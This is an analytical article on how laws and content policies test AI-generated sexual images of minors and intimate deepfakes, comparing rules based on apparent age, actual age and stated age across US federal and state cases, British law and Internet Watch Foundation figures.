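# Appearance-based and fact-based prohibitions in generative AI content policy

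## What a content rule can test

Generative AI systems make pictures from written prompts or by altering pictures that a user supplies. Legislatures and the companies that run these systems prohibit some of the resulting images. Most of the argument concerns child sexual abuse material (CSAM), which many statutes call child pornography, and intimate deepfakes, which are synthetic nude or sexual images of an identifiable real person. Some rules depend on how an image looks, such as whether the person appears to be a child or whether the picture could pass for a photograph. Others depend on a fact about a real person, such as her age, her identity or whether she consented. Both kinds of rule prohibit many of the same images, but they give different results for adults who look young, children who look older, and people who do not exist.

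### One woman, three pictures

Consider three sexual images. The first is a photograph of a 23-year-old woman who looks 16, taken and shared with her consent. Someone made the second by altering an ordinary photograph of her with AI, without asking her. An image generator made the third entirely from a user's prompt that gave the woman's age as 23. The woman it shows looks just as young but matches no real person.

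An appearance-based rule tests what a viewer would perceive in the output, whatever the facts behind it. A ban on sexual images of anyone who appears to be under 18 covers all three pictures regardless of the age on the woman's passport, because her apparent age, the age a viewer would assign from looks alone, is 16 in each.

A fact-based rule tests a fact about a real person. A rule against sexual images of people whose actual age is under 18 forbids neither the photograph nor the altered photograph, because the woman in them is 23. A rule against sexual images made without consent permits the photograph and forbids the altered one. A purely fact-based rule can't be applied to the invented woman, because she has no date of birth and can neither consent nor refuse.

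Presentation-based rules test how a prompt, caption or role presents the person, in this case her stated age. Under such a rule, all three pictures are lawful if the caption gives the woman's age as 23 and unlawful if it gives 15, even though the pictures themselves don't change. England and Wales adopted a rule of this type for pornography in which adults pretend to be under 16, with effect from November 6, 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *UK Government To Ban Porn Showing Choking and Depicting Incest Starting November* (2026).

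Statutes often combine these tests. The U.S. Code's definition of child pornography includes any image whose production used a real minor, which is a test of fact. It also includes a computer-generated image "indistinguishable" from one of a real minor, which is a test of appearance because it depends on what an ordinary viewer would conclude. A third clause mixes the two by covering images that someone has created or altered so that an identifiable minor appears to engage in sexual conduct. The conduct need only appear to happen, but the minor must be a real and recognizable person. Until 2003, the definition also had a presentation clause, which covered material that a seller advertised or described in a way that suggested it showed a minor.

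Drafters can also combine tests. The 1996 version of the same definition covered images that merely appeared to show a minor, but a person charged with distribution had a complete defense if he proved that the subject was an adult and had not promoted the picture as showing a minor. Congress did not extend that defense to people charged with possession, according to a US court opinion in the Legal Tools database. The shop could therefore have relied on the 23-year-old's birth certificate, but the customer could not. In Britain, an amendment recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2025) proposed adding "or a person who appears to be or is implied to be a child" after the word "child" in the main indecent-photograph offense. Under that wording, fact, appearance or presentation would each have been sufficient.

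### What facts lie behind each kind of image

Whether a fact-based rule can work at all depends on how the image came about.

| Kind of image | Actual age | Identity | Consent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph | Exists: the subject's age when the picture was taken | Exists | Exists, for taking and for sharing |
| Morphed image (an altered picture of a real, identifiable person) | Exists, possibly at two dates | Exists | Exists, for the alteration as well as the original |
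| Fully synthetic photorealistic image | None | None | None |
| Drawing | None, unless it portrays a real person | Only if it portrays a real person | Only if it portrays a real person |

The two dates in the second row matter. If someone now alters a picture of the woman taken when she was 15, she is an adult at the time of the alteration, but the U.S. Code definition of an identifiable minor includes a person "whose image as a minor was used" to make the new picture. To establish identity under the same definition, the prosecution must show that the person is recognizable as an actual person, by face, likeness or a feature such as a birthmark, but it need not prove who she is.

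The line between morphed and fully synthetic images is less firm than it looks in the table. *Operationalizing NCII and CSAM Law in the Age of AI* (Mai, Heine and colleagues, 2026) explains that face swaps and partial edits start from a real person's image, while complete generation may involve no real individual. But a generator can reproduce all or part of a face from its training data. The paper describes a study of six synthetic face systems that used a similarity threshold and matched generated faces to real training faces in every dataset. Human reviewers then rejected some of those matches, including ones with no visible face. Existing guidance does not specify how close a resemblance makes someone identifiable. The claim that a person in an image does not exist is therefore usually an inference that can be wrong.

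Even when the person shown is wholly invented, a content rule may also be able to test whether the model's training data included photographs of real abuse, which no one can tell by looking at the image. In *Addressing Computer-Generated Child Sex Abuse Imagery*, Pfefferkorn (2024) treats images from such models as a separate category and argues that US law can probably prohibit them because real children suffered in the making of them.

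Drawings are distinguished from photorealistic images by their appearance, not by how they were made. Ofcom, the British communications regulator, groups cartoon-like or highly stylized AI-generated images with drawings in its *Illegal content judgements guidance* for online services, placing them under a separate offense with narrower conditions. The US definition of "indistinguishable" likewise excludes drawings, cartoons, sculptures and paintings. Other images are realistic but do not quite pass for photographs. *Criminal Liability of Generative Artificial Intelligence Providers* (2026) notes that legal frameworks typically treat these and photorealistic images as one class.

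### Appearance as criterion and appearance as evidence

Much confusion about apparent age arises because appearance can matter in two ways. An appearance-based rule forbids content in which someone looks under 18, while under a rule about actual age, looking under 18 is evidence of a violation that other evidence can outweigh.

For photographs, the test in Ofcom's guidance is whether the subject is under 18. Moderators infer this from the subject's general appearance and from captions, comments and other context. They start with appearance only because better evidence is usually missing. Where no hard evidence of age exists, they should treat the subject as a child if a reasonable person would assume the subject was one. In harder cases, they can also use age checks, account information or the subject's own statement.

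A pseudo-photograph is an image that appears to be a photograph. In Ofcom's view, the term includes AI-generated imagery, deepfakes and other manipulated media. If the predominant impression a pseudo-photograph gives is that the person shown is a child, a service should treat the image as showing a child, even if some physical characteristics are those of an adult or the child is a fictional character.

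The 23-year-old's passport disproves the allegation about the original photograph. It no longer helps once someone has altered the picture with AI, even though she is the same woman and looks the same age. This result is odd but defensible, because a rule for synthetic images must also cover subjects who have no passports. It does mean that editing can move a real adult from one legal test to the other.

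A prosecution in Puerto Rico shows how unreliable appearance can be as evidence of age. Héctor Ramos-Vega, the public defender in the case, described it in The Federal Lawyer (2010). Customs officers in San Juan found commercial pornographic DVDs in a traveler's bag. A customs officer, two federal agents and two pediatricians all judged that the performer in one film was a minor, and at trial a pediatrician testified to being "100 percent sure." The defense found the performer through an ordinary web search. She came to court at 23 with documents proving that she had been 19 when she made the film, and the government moved to dismiss charges that carried at least five years in prison.

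This is a defense lawyer's account of one trial, so it can't show how often such mistakes occur. It does show that the defendant needed a real woman with a date of birth who was willing to testify. If a generator had invented the performer, there would have been no such witness and no actual age against which to check the pediatrician's opinion. US law tries to make performers' ages easier to establish by requiring producers of sexually explicit material to examine each performer's identity document and record her name and date of birth, but this also depends on there being a real performer.

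Whether a moderation decision is mistaken therefore depends on which rule applies. Blocking the 23-year-old's photograph is correct under an appearance-based rule, but it is a false positive under an actual-age rule, which does not cover the photograph.

### Two reasons for prohibition

The test a rule should use depends on why the image is forbidden. The two main reasons are that the image may harm the person it shows, or that it may do harm regardless of who it shows, through its effect on viewers, potential victims or the police.

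Harm to the subject supports fact-based or mixed rules. The law on intimate images of adults rests almost entirely on this harm, so it requires a real, identifiable person who has not consented. Mai and colleagues give the case of a suspect who possesses an AI-generated intimate image of unknown origin, which is not non-consensual intimate imagery if its subject is fictional. This kind of harm is not complete until viewers recognize the subject, so likeness still matters as a link to a real person.

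Harms thought to come from the content itself, whether or not its subject exists, support rules about appearance or presentation. *AI Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (Ó Ciardha, Buckley and Portnoff, 2025) lists seven harms of synthetic CSAM. Two clearly require a real child in the image: images of actual children, including known victims of abuse, and images that adolescents make of their peers. The others are use in grooming and extortion, normalization, a gateway into offending, a commercial market, and the burden on investigators who must work out whether a child in a realistic image exists and needs help. Extortion often requires the victim's own likeness, but grooming does not, and the remaining harms can result from images of children who do not exist.

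The evidence for these harms is uneven. For normalization and escalation, Ó Ciardha and colleagues rely partly on a 2022 study of CSAM users, in which heavier use and more extreme material were associated with a greater likelihood of seeking contact with children. This finding is correlational and does not isolate synthetic images. Ó Ciardha and colleagues also acknowledge population studies in which wider access to pornography accompanied lower rates of sexual offending, but reply that such natural experiments are hard to interpret. The burden on investigators is a stronger argument because it does not depend on how images affect people, though it is also narrower, since it supports a ban on images that could pass for photographs and gives no reason to forbid a drawing.

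The opposing claim is that material involving no real child may not be inherently harmful, and might even divert some people from offending. Ó Ciardha and colleagues attribute versions of this claim to the philosophers Moen and Sterri, who wrote before current image generators. Part of the reply is that synthetic CSAM does involve real children in practice, through training data and images of identifiable minors. That is true and important, but it concerns harm to subjects, which a fact-based rule already covers. A ban on images of wholly invented children has to be justified by the content-based harms.

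US law separates prohibitions based on fact from those based on appearance. Pfefferkorn explains that child pornography law rests on injury to real children, while obscenity law prohibits material for its content, whether or not the minor depicted exists. The Supreme Court enforced this division in *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002). Among state laws on AI-generated images, Arizona's requires an actual minor and Texas's does not, according to WashU Law's *Explicit Images*.

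### Counting errors

Services apply these rules to far more images than people can review, so they use classifiers, which are programs that score each image. The service blocks any image that scores above a decision threshold. A false negative is an image that the rule covers but the classifier misses. Precision is the share of flagged images that the rule covers, and recall is the share of covered images that the classifier flags.

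Suppose a service screens 10,000 photographs of real people (the numbers here are invented). One hundred subjects are under 18, and 80 of those look under 18. Another 200 are adults who look under 18. A rule based on actual age therefore covers 100 photographs, and a rule based on apparent age covers 280. The service uses the same classifier for both rules, and it scores how young each subject looks.

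| Rule | Threshold | Flagged | Rightly flagged | False positives | False negatives | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual age | 0.5 | 300 | 80 | 220 | 20 | 27% | 80% |
| Actual age | 0.9 | 100 | 40 | 60 | 60 | 40% | 40% |
| Apparent age | 0.5 | 300 | 255 | 45 | 25 | 85% | 91% |
| Apparent age | 0.9 | 100 | 98 | 2 | 182 | 98% | 35% |

Raising the classifier's threshold improves precision and lowers recall under either rule, but the choice of rule makes a larger difference. At a threshold of 0.5, the classifier flags the same 300 pictures under both rules, but its precision is 27% under the fact-based rule and 85% under the appearance-based rule, because 180 of those pictures show adults who look under 18.

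The 91% recall excludes the 20 actual minors who look like adults, because the apparent-age rule does not cover them. If the classifier passes 15 of them at the lower threshold, those 15 do not count as false negatives, although anyone who supports the rule in order to protect real subjects would want them caught.

If all 10,000 pictures showed invented people, the apparent-age rows could stay as they are. The actual-age rule would cover no pictures, so every flag would be a false positive and recall would be undefined.

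## Apparent age in United States law

US law on sexual images of children originally depended on the person's actual age. Congress tried in 1996 and again in 2003 to extend it to images in which the person only looks like a child, and several states have since done the same. Most of the litigation has been about whether a legislature may punish such an image if it was made without using a real child.

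Two decisions about adult pornography, neither of which depends on anyone's age, form the background to these cases. Law.co's *United States v. Steven Anderegg* (2026), a federal appeals decision on AI-generated images, summarizes *Stanley v. Georgia* (1969), in which police found three reels of obscene film in a man's home. The Supreme Court held that a state has broad power to regulate obscenity but may not punish someone merely for possessing it at home. Under the current definition, from *Miller v. California* (1973), a work is obscene if the average person, applying community standards, would find that as a whole it appeals to prurient interest, if it shows sexual conduct in a patently offensive way, and if it lacks serious literary, artistic, political or scientific value.

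### From the child filmed to the picture at home

In *New York v. Ferber* (1982), the U.S. Supreme Court made child pornography a category separate from obscenity. New York prohibited the distribution of films and photographs showing sexual conduct by children under 16, whether or not the material was obscene, and had convicted a man who sold two such films to an undercover officer. He argued that the state should have to prove obscenity, but the Court answered that the *Miller* test for obscenity is unrelated to the harm at issue, because a film can have serious artistic value and still record the abuse of a child. Circulating the film makes that harm worse, and selling it gives producers a reason to make more. The statute and the reasons for upholding it therefore both depended on the actual age of the child filmed or photographed.

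The Court in *Ferber* also considered what filmmakers would lose. It noted that if a work needed such a scene, "a person over the statutory age who perhaps looked younger could be utilized." A footnote added that this was not merely a hypothetical possibility. The option of casting an adult who looks younger, such as the 23-year-old who looks 16, was thus one of the Court's reasons for thinking that the rule would restrict artists little. A ban on apparent minors removes that option.

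Some states already used apparent age to define a child. Another footnote in *Ferber* lists Indiana, which covered anyone who was or appeared to be under 16, and Illinois and Nebraska, which covered people under 16 and anyone who appeared prepubescent. The Court did not comment on these definitions, although it had suggested using a person over the statutory age who looked younger, which Indiana's definition would have prohibited if that person looked under 16. The Court held that the nature of the harm required states to limit the offense to works that visually depict sexual conduct by children below a specified age. Depictions that were not obscene and did not reproduce a live performance kept their First Amendment protection.

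After *Ferber*, which concerned sellers, the Court upheld Ohio's ban on possession in *Osborne v. Ohio* (1990). Police had found four sexually explicit photographs of adolescents in a man's home, and he relied on *Stanley* in his defense. The Court reasoned that Georgia's law in *Stanley* was meant to protect the viewer's mind from obscenity, whereas Ohio's was meant to protect the children in the pictures by destroying the market for such material. It added that a possession ban encourages owners to destroy a lasting record of abuse, and that offenders appear to use such pictures to seduce other children. That last reason could also apply to a picture of a child who does not exist, and the government soon tried to build on it.

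### The 1996 ban on images that "appear to be" of a minor

The Child Pornography Prevention Act of 1996 extended the federal ban to any image that "is, or appears to be," of a minor engaging in sexually explicit conduct. The phrase "appears to be" covered youthful-looking adults and computer-generated figures. The Free Speech Coalition, a trade association for the adult-entertainment industry, challenged that phrase and a clause on how sellers presented the material.

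In *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002), the U.S. Supreme Court struck down both provisions as overbroad, meaning that they prohibited a substantial amount of protected speech. Congress had not tied the ban to obscenity, so it covered pictures of what appear to be 17-year-olds even when they did not offend community standards. A single graphic scene would also have exposed the owner of an acclaimed film to severe punishment, regardless of the film's value as a whole. *Ferber* could not support the ban either, because that decision rested on how the material was made. Producing what the Court called virtual child pornography does not involve abusing a child, so in its view such an image records no crime and creates no victim.

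The government had four further arguments:

- **Grooming.** Offenders could use virtual images to seduce children. The Court replied that the risk of such material reaching children does not justify denying adults speech that is lawful for them.
- **Encouragement.** Virtual images could whet the appetites of pedophiles and lead them to offend. The Court held that a mere tendency to encourage unlawful acts is not a sufficient reason for a ban, and that the government had shown only a remote connection with actual abuse.
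- **The market.** The government said it had to prohibit virtual images in order to eliminate the market for real ones. The Court found this implausible. If buyers treated the two as interchangeable, few producers would risk prosecution for abusing real children when fictional images would do.
- **Difficulty of proof.** If virtual images look like real ones, prosecutors may struggle to convict people who use actual children. The Court answered that the government may not suppress lawful speech as a means of suppressing unlawful speech.

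Better evidence could in principle revive the argument that the images encourage abuse, since the Court said it would need a "significantly stronger, more direct connection" between the two. The Court's reply to the argument about proof rests on a legal principle, so new evidence is less likely to change it. Two justices expected technology to cause problems on this point.

Justice Clarence Thomas agreed that the 1996 provisions were invalid. But he wrote that the government might have a compelling interest in regulating some narrow category of lawful speech if defendants began to escape conviction because prosecutors could not prove that their images showed real children. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor warned that rapidly advancing technology would soon make it all but impossible to enforce the ban on real material.

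O'Connor would have kept part of the statute. As Graeff (2025) explains in *Brasse v. State*, a Maryland appeals decision, O'Connor agreed that Congress could not ban pornography featuring youthful-looking adults, but she did not think the challengers had shown that the ban on virtual images was overbroad. Chief Justice William Rehnquist and Justice Antonin Scalia joined the part of her opinion on virtual images. She proposed reading "appears to be" as "virtually indistinguishable from" to exclude cartoons and sketches.

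O'Connor's reading is a sensible compromise, but nobody can apply it just by looking at the picture. It would permit a photograph of the 23-year-old and prohibit a generated image of a woman who looks just like her, though the two might be impossible to tell apart. A court would still have to find out how each one was made.

### What Congress changed in 2003

Congress adopted much of O'Connor's wording in the PROTECT Act of 2003, which replaced "appears to be" with the "indistinguishable" test in the current definition of child pornography. Apparent age was enough under the 1996 wording, but the 2003 wording also requires the image to look real, so a drawn figure falls outside the definition however young it appears.

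The change also gave appearance a different role at trial. *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (Hall and Carpenter, 2026), written on behalf of a man convicted over drawn images, quotes the Senate committee's report on the bill. The committee intended prosecutors to establish their case by showing that the children appeared virtually indistinguishable from actual minors. The defendant would then have an absolute defense if he could show that nobody had used an actual minor to produce the material. Appearance would therefore be enough to shift the burden of proof to the defendant, but whether an actual minor was used could still decide the case.

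The 23-year-old's photograph would meet the definition, but a defendant could use her birth certificate to establish the defense. A person who generated an image of an invented woman might be able to prove its origin with saved prompts and files. Someone who downloaded the same image from a stranger would find that much harder, though his possession of it would be no more harmful to a real child.

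The committee did not expect many defendants to be in that position. In its report, it described fully virtual production as time-consuming and prohibitively costly, and concluded that the overwhelming majority of child pornography still depicted actual children. A realistic appearance was therefore good evidence of a real child in 2003. Hall and Carpenter observe that generation is now relatively cheap and available to almost anyone online. As synthetic images make up more of the realistic material, a realistic appearance becomes weaker evidence of a real child, and more defendants will be telling the truth when they say that no child was involved.

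In the same report, the committee considered child pornography a byproduct of sexual abuse and not the primary reason for it. When the Court rejected the market argument the year before, it assumed that producers would switch to fictional images to avoid prosecution. If the committee was right, the Court was too quick to assume this, because many producers would commit the abuse anyway. But the committee's view also weakens the government's argument. If offenders do not abuse children mainly to make pictures, closing the market for pictures will prevent less abuse than the Court supposed in *Osborne*.

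#### An offense that needs no real child

The PROTECT Act also created an obscenity offense, 18 U.S.C. § 1466A, that applies even if the minor depicted does not exist. It prohibits making, distributing or receiving an obscene picture, including a drawing or cartoon, of a minor engaging in sexually explicit conduct, and possessing one in order to distribute it. A parallel subsection prohibits simple possession.

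Jurors can judge an invented minor's age only from the picture and any accompanying words, so apparent or stated age is enough to bring an image within the statute. To convict, the prosecution must also prove obscenity, which is what takes the image outside First Amendment protection.

A second branch of § 1466A keeps the 1996 phrase "is, or appears to be." It applies to a narrower range of sexual acts, including intercourse, and only where the image lacks serious literary, artistic, political or scientific value. That condition corresponds to one part of the *Miller* test, but the branch omits the other two, prurient appeal and patent offensiveness. This makes it harder to defend as an obscenity law than the branch that requires obscenity.

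#### Offers and beliefs

Congress also rewrote the clause on presentation. Under the 1996 version, a sexually explicit film with no youthful actors could count as child pornography if its box gave the false impression that it showed minors. Because the clause was part of the definition of child pornography, the film still counted as such when it was held by people who had played no part in selling it.

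The replacement instead punishes anyone who advertises or solicits material in a way that reflects a belief that it is child pornography, or that is intended to make another person believe so. In *United States v. Williams* (2008), as Graeff notes, the Supreme Court held that this provision was not overbroad. A seller who passes off a generated image as a photograph of a real child can therefore commit the offense even though no such child exists. The seller's description does not make the image itself child pornography, so it does not make a later owner guilty.

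### Drawn images and the *Seaton* case

The obscenity offense covers images that nobody could mistake for photographs. In *United States v. Eddie Seaton* (2025), the Eighth Circuit considered three anime images of minors that officers had found on an Arkansas man's computer, along with a cache of deleted child pornography. A jury had convicted him of receiving the drawings under § 1466A and, on a separate count, of possessing the deleted material.

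Seaton argued that the First Amendment protected the drawings because they did not depict real children. The court rejected this argument in an unpublished opinion on October 24, 2025. It explained that § 1466A requires obscenity, unlike the law in *Free Speech Coalition*, and that the First Amendment does not protect obscene images of real or fictional children. The court also found that a reasonable jury could consider these images obscene.

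On March 5, 2026, Hall and Carpenter asked the Supreme Court to review the conviction. They argue that § 1466A requires a real or nearly real child, which is hard to reconcile with the statute because it lists cartoons and expressly says that the child need not exist. Their objection to the statute's severity is more persuasive. Congress applied the penalties for child pornography to an offense that may involve no real child, even though courts had justified treating child pornography differently by the harm it does to real children. But the government can punish the distribution of ordinary obscenity without identifying a victim, so this is a better argument against the length of the sentence than against the conviction.

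On March 27, Solicitor General D. John Sauer waived the government's right to respond to the petition unless the Supreme Court requested a response (Sauer, 2026, *Waiver*).

### *United States v. Anderegg*

Seaton was convicted of receiving obscene images. The Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Illinois, Indiana and Wisconsin, had to decide whether the government could punish someone for keeping such images at home.

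According to allegations in the opinion published by Law.co, Meta reported an Instagram user in October 2023 for sending apparently AI-generated sexual images of children to a minor's account. The user had told the minor that he made the images by typing prompts into the image generator Stable Diffusion. Investigators traced the account to Steven Anderegg, a software engineer, and searched his home and devices. They allege that he had installed the generator on his laptop and used it to make hundreds of photorealistic images. The government concedes that the images do not depict an actual child and cannot be linked to one.

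Prosecutors brought four counts:

| Count | Charge | Status after August 25, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Producing obscene images of minors | Remains |
| 2 | Distributing them | Remains |
| 3 | Transferring them to a minor under 16 | Remains |
| 4 | Possessing them | Dismissed |

The district court in Wisconsin dismissed Count 4 under *Stanley* and refused to dismiss the others. The government appealed the dismissal, and a three-judge panel affirmed it.

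#### Why the possession count fell

The government first tried to distinguish *Stanley* by arguing that Count 4 punished more than possession at home. To convict Anderegg of possession, it would have to prove a link with interstate commerce, which it planned to do by showing that his computer had crossed state lines and that he had downloaded Stable Diffusion from the internet. Judge Lee, writing for the court, was not convinced, because the commerce requirement exists mainly to give Congress authority to legislate, and the films in *Stanley* had almost certainly crossed state lines too. At oral argument, the government had also conceded that Count 4 would rest solely on Anderegg's possession of the images in his home.

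The court also rejected the argument that *Stanley* protects only obscene images of adults. The government relied on a sentence in *Williams* that contrasts child pornography with "obscene material involving adults." Lee read the sentence as restating the usual distinction between child pornography and obscenity in general. The decision in *Stanley* had depended on where the defendant kept the material, not on what it showed.

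The remaining question was whether child protection could override *Stanley*, as it had in *Osborne*. Because the pictures showed no actual child, the government had to argue from their effects: that offenders could use them for grooming, that they normalized sexual activity with children, that banning them would shrink the market for real material, and that realistic fakes made real cases harder to prove. The Supreme Court had rejected each of these arguments in *Free Speech Coalition*.

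The government pointed out that the 1996 law had covered material that was not obscene, while § 1466A requires obscenity. This distinction helps the government defend a distribution charge, as *Seaton* shows, but not a charge of possession at home, because *Stanley* protects the possession of obscene material there.

The court compared the government's brief with the one the government had filed in *Free Speech Coalition* and found the same claims about grooming. The court's own short survey of research was inconclusive. In 2021, the U.S. Sentencing Commission reported that 43.9% of possession offenders had engaged in aggravating conduct before or during the offense. But in 2012 it had reported that most research did not suggest that viewing child pornography causes sexual offenses in the absence of other risk factors. The 43.9% figure describes people convicted of child pornography offenses,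 so it cannot show what effect the pictures had on them, let alone the effect of synthetic ones.

The court said it had misgivings about applying a 2002 decision to current image generators, but held that only the Supreme Court could change the rule.

#### How far the decision goes

The Seventh Circuit held § 1466A's possession offense unconstitutional only as applied to Anderegg's alleged possession at home. That ruling is compatible with the Eighth Circuit's 2019 decision upholding the same subsection, because the Eighth Circuit rejected the broader claim that the subsection was invalid on its face.

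Anderegg still faces trial on the counts of production, distribution and transfer. The transfer count deals with grooming more directly than the possession count did, since it alleges that he sent the images to a minor. Oddly, the government may still try him for producing the images but no longer for possessing them, although the two are almost the same act for a person who runs a generator on his own laptop. The court did not decide whether *Stanley* bears on private production, because only Count 4 was before it.

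The photorealism of the images did not affect the outcome. Under § 1466A, the same analysis would apply to an obscene cartoon kept at home. The court did not rule on the separate "indistinguishable" definition, which requires realism. The court's reading of *Free Speech Coalition* would help a defendant who challenged that definition over images the government conceded were virtual. However, Congress drafted the definition with *Free Speech Coalition* in mind and provided a defense for such cases.

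#### The request for guidance

Lee also wrote a concurrence, joined by Judge Kolar, asking the Supreme Court for guidance if an appropriate case arises. He recalled the warnings of O'Connor and Thomas and wrote that, according to some experts, their predictions may have come true. He cited reports that AI-generated images are a growing burden on police and that offenders may disguise photographs of real abuse as computer-generated.

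Lee also made an argument that the government had not raised. Researchers had found hundreds of CSAM images in a major dataset used to train image generators. Lee suggested that if developers or users want such images for training, demand for synthetic material could increase demand for photographs of real abuse, which was the concern in *Osborne*. This is the most promising way around *Free Speech Coalition*, because it involves harm to real children, which the Court found missing in 2002. But the government would have to prove that demand had increased. Abuse images in a dataset show that a model may have learned from them, but not that anyone produced or bought more of them as a result. Lee accepted that the record in *Anderegg* was insufficient to settle the question.

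*7th Circuit affirms First Amendment bars criminal count for possessing fake AI-generated*, published by Chat GPT Is Eating the World on September 6, 2026, called the case "likely to reach the Supreme Court."

### What state laws test

States have to work within the same constitutional limits, but they have chosen different tests for generated images.

| State | Test for a generated image | Must it show a real child? |
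|---|---|---|
| Maryland | Indistinguishable from an actual and identifiable child under 16 | Yes, as the state's appellate court reads the law |
| Arizona | A viewer would reasonably conclude that it shows an actual minor | No |
| Texas | Appears to depict a child | No |
| North Carolina, exploitation offenses | Appears to show an identifiable minor | Yes |
| North Carolina, obscenity offense | Depicts a minor and is obscene | No |
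| Louisiana | Depicts a child, who need not be a natural person | No |

In *Brasse v. State*, decided on March 27, 2025, Judge Graeff read "actual and identifiable child" in Maryland's statute to require a real child whose identity someone can ascertain. The wording still sounds like an appearance test, since it depends on what an ordinary person would conclude about the image. A man convicted over a video of a real child had argued that the statute was overbroad because it also prohibited images of children who do not exist. Graeff rejected that challenge, and her reading puts the law close to the federal provision on morphed images.

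That reading leaves a difficult case in which a generator invents a face that happens to match a real child whom the state could identify at trial. Graeff acknowledged the concern but knew of no such prosecution, and a merely conceivable application is not enough to invalidate a statute on its face. Before the bill became law, the state's attorney general had read it more broadly, as applying even where nobody had used a child to make the material, so long as an actual and identifiable child appeared to be involved. A coincidental match is more plausible than it was when the legislature adopted this wording in 2019, because people can now generate enormous numbers of faces.

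Arizona's *HB 2678*, which the governor signed, put the appearance test into the definition of a minor. According to the Arizona House of Representatives' summary, "minor" now includes a visual depiction indistinguishable from an actual minor. WashU Law's earlier description of the law as requiring an actual minor is therefore mistaken. The law also extends the category of dangerous crimes against children to depictions indistinguishable from an actual minor under 15, so a court may have to decide whether an invented person looks 14 or 15, a much finer judgment than whether the person looks like a child or an adult.

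Texas's SB 20, which also applies even when no actual minor is involved, took effect on September 1, 2025. WashU Law notes that prohibitions this broad may raise First Amendment concerns under *Free Speech Coalition*. A prosecution merely for keeping wholly synthetic images at home would also face the objection that succeeded in *Anderegg*. Texas courts must follow *Stanley*, even though Seventh Circuit decisions do not bind them.

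North Carolina separated the two theories in 2024. According to the UNC School of Government, the legislature extended its existing exploitation offenses to material altered to show an identifiable minor, and created another offense, which covers possession, for obscene images of a minor, whether or not the minor exists. The School of Government advises prosecutors who can prove that an image shows an actual minor to consider the exploitation charge instead, because the Constitution does not protect possession of that material. It adds that proving the subject's age may be hard without evidence of the subject's identity and the date of the picture, even though the statute does not require proof of identity.

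The Louisiana Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 110* (2026) is unusual in listing what a judge or jury may consider when deciding a person's age. The factors include physical development, the context in which the person appears, any age given in accompanying text, and expert opinion. Courts may also admit other evidence that is probative and reasonably reliable. The list covers both apparent and stated age, and leaves room for proof of actual age.

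The bill does not apply these factors consistently. It creates an offense of using an image of a child under 17 to train an AI model to produce CSAM. The offense depends on the child's actual age when the image was made, but the section on proof allows the jury to consider whether the person in the training image appears to be under 17. A photograph of the 23-year-old would not meet the definition of the offense, but a jury could still find that the person in it appears to be under 17.

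The bill covers wholly invented children, since it provides that the child in an image need not be a natural person. However, its factors for the jury apply only to a natural person shown in a photograph or recording and to images used for training. The jury therefore has no list of factors for a fully synthetic picture, where appearance matters most because there is no birth certificate to check.

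## Apparent age in the law of other countries

*Free Speech Coalition* limits the power of American legislatures to punish sexual images for how young someone looks. Most other legal systems have no such limit. Britain, Canada, France, Germany and South Korea all prohibit some images because the person in them appears to be a child, and a European Union directive has a clause to the same effect. These laws differ in how they treat images of, for example, a 23-year-old who looks 16. In some countries, a defendant can avoid conviction by proving that she is an adult. In others, her real age does not matter, although some of those laws apply only if she looks unmistakably like a minor.

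### Photographs and pseudo-photographs in Britain

British law goes by actual age when the image is an ordinary photograph. The Protection of Children Act 1978, which covers England and Wales, makes it an offense to take, make or distribute an indecent photograph of anyone under 18. A court treats the subject as a child if the evidence as a whole suggests that they were under 18, so the birth certificate of the woman in the Puerto Rico case would defeat the charge. Without such proof, jurors judge the subject's age from the picture. In *R v Land* (1998), the Court of Appeal held that they do not need an expert's help to do so. The pediatrician who was "100 percent sure" in the Puerto Rico case would probably not have testified in England, but English jurors might have made the same mistake without him.

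In 1994, Parliament extended the Act to pseudo-photographs, which are judged by apparent rather than actual age. The "predominant impression" test in Ofcom's guidance comes from this amendment. Under that test, an image can be illegal even if it shows some adult features. Without it, someone could have joined a child's face to an adult's body and argued that the result did not show a child. The wording suits generated images equally well, since they can also mix childlike and adult features.

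Under English law, proving that the subject of a pseudo-photograph is an adult is not a defense. The law does have defenses for people who had a legitimate reason to hold an image, or who had not seen it and had no cause to suspect what it was.

A lot therefore depends on whether an image appears to be a photograph. In *Goodland v DPP* (2000), the defendant had taped part of one photograph onto another. The High Court held that the result did not appear to be a photograph because it was visibly two, but suggested that a photocopy of it might have. Image generators produce a single image without a taped join.

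The Coroners and Justice Act 2009 covers pictures that could not pass for photographs, making it an offense to possess a "prohibited image" of a child. It uses the same impression test as the 1978 Act and states that the child may be imaginary, but also requires the image to be pornographic, to show certain acts or focus on certain parts of the body, and to be grossly offensive, disgusting or otherwise obscene. The maximum sentence is three years, compared with five for possessing an indecent photograph or pseudo-photograph and ten for making or distributing one.

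Neither Act requires a real child, and both apply to someone who keeps the images at home. Gullon-Scott (2026), in *Why A US Ruling On AI Child Abuse Images Would Not Survive*, argues that the American approach would fail in Britain. Britain has no equivalent of *Stanley*, and the European Convention on Human Rights allows a state to interfere with the right to private life for purposes that include preventing crime and protecting morals.

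### How the Internet Watch Foundation sorts generated images

The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) is a British organization that assesses suspected CSAM and works to have it removed, so its analysts must decide which of the two Acts an AI image falls under. According to the IWF's *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Imagery*, they treat an image like a photograph if nobody could distinguish it from one. Such images go onto the IWF's main lists of web addresses and hashes (digital fingerprints of known files). Cartoon-style and other visibly computer-made images count as prohibited images and go onto a separate list.

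This is slightly stricter than the statute. An image that appears to be a photograph at first sight would still meet the definition in the 1978 Act, even if a careful viewer would notice that it is not one.

In 2025, the IWF classed 4,586 AI-generated images as realistic CSAM and 81 as prohibited images, the offense that covers drawings. Prohibited images therefore made up less than 2% of the total, but that offense also has a higher threshold, so some drawings that analysts saw may have been lawful. The IWF's *Harm without limits* (2026) gives a total of 8,029 for the same year because it includes 3,443 videos as well as the 4,586 still images.

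A third figure is harder to reconcile. Pandey (2026), in *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%*, reports that the IWF found 6,310 images in the first half of 2026, against 4,512 in all of 2025. The 2025 figure is 74 lower than the IWF's other count of still images for that year. Using the other count would only lower the increase from 40% to 38%.

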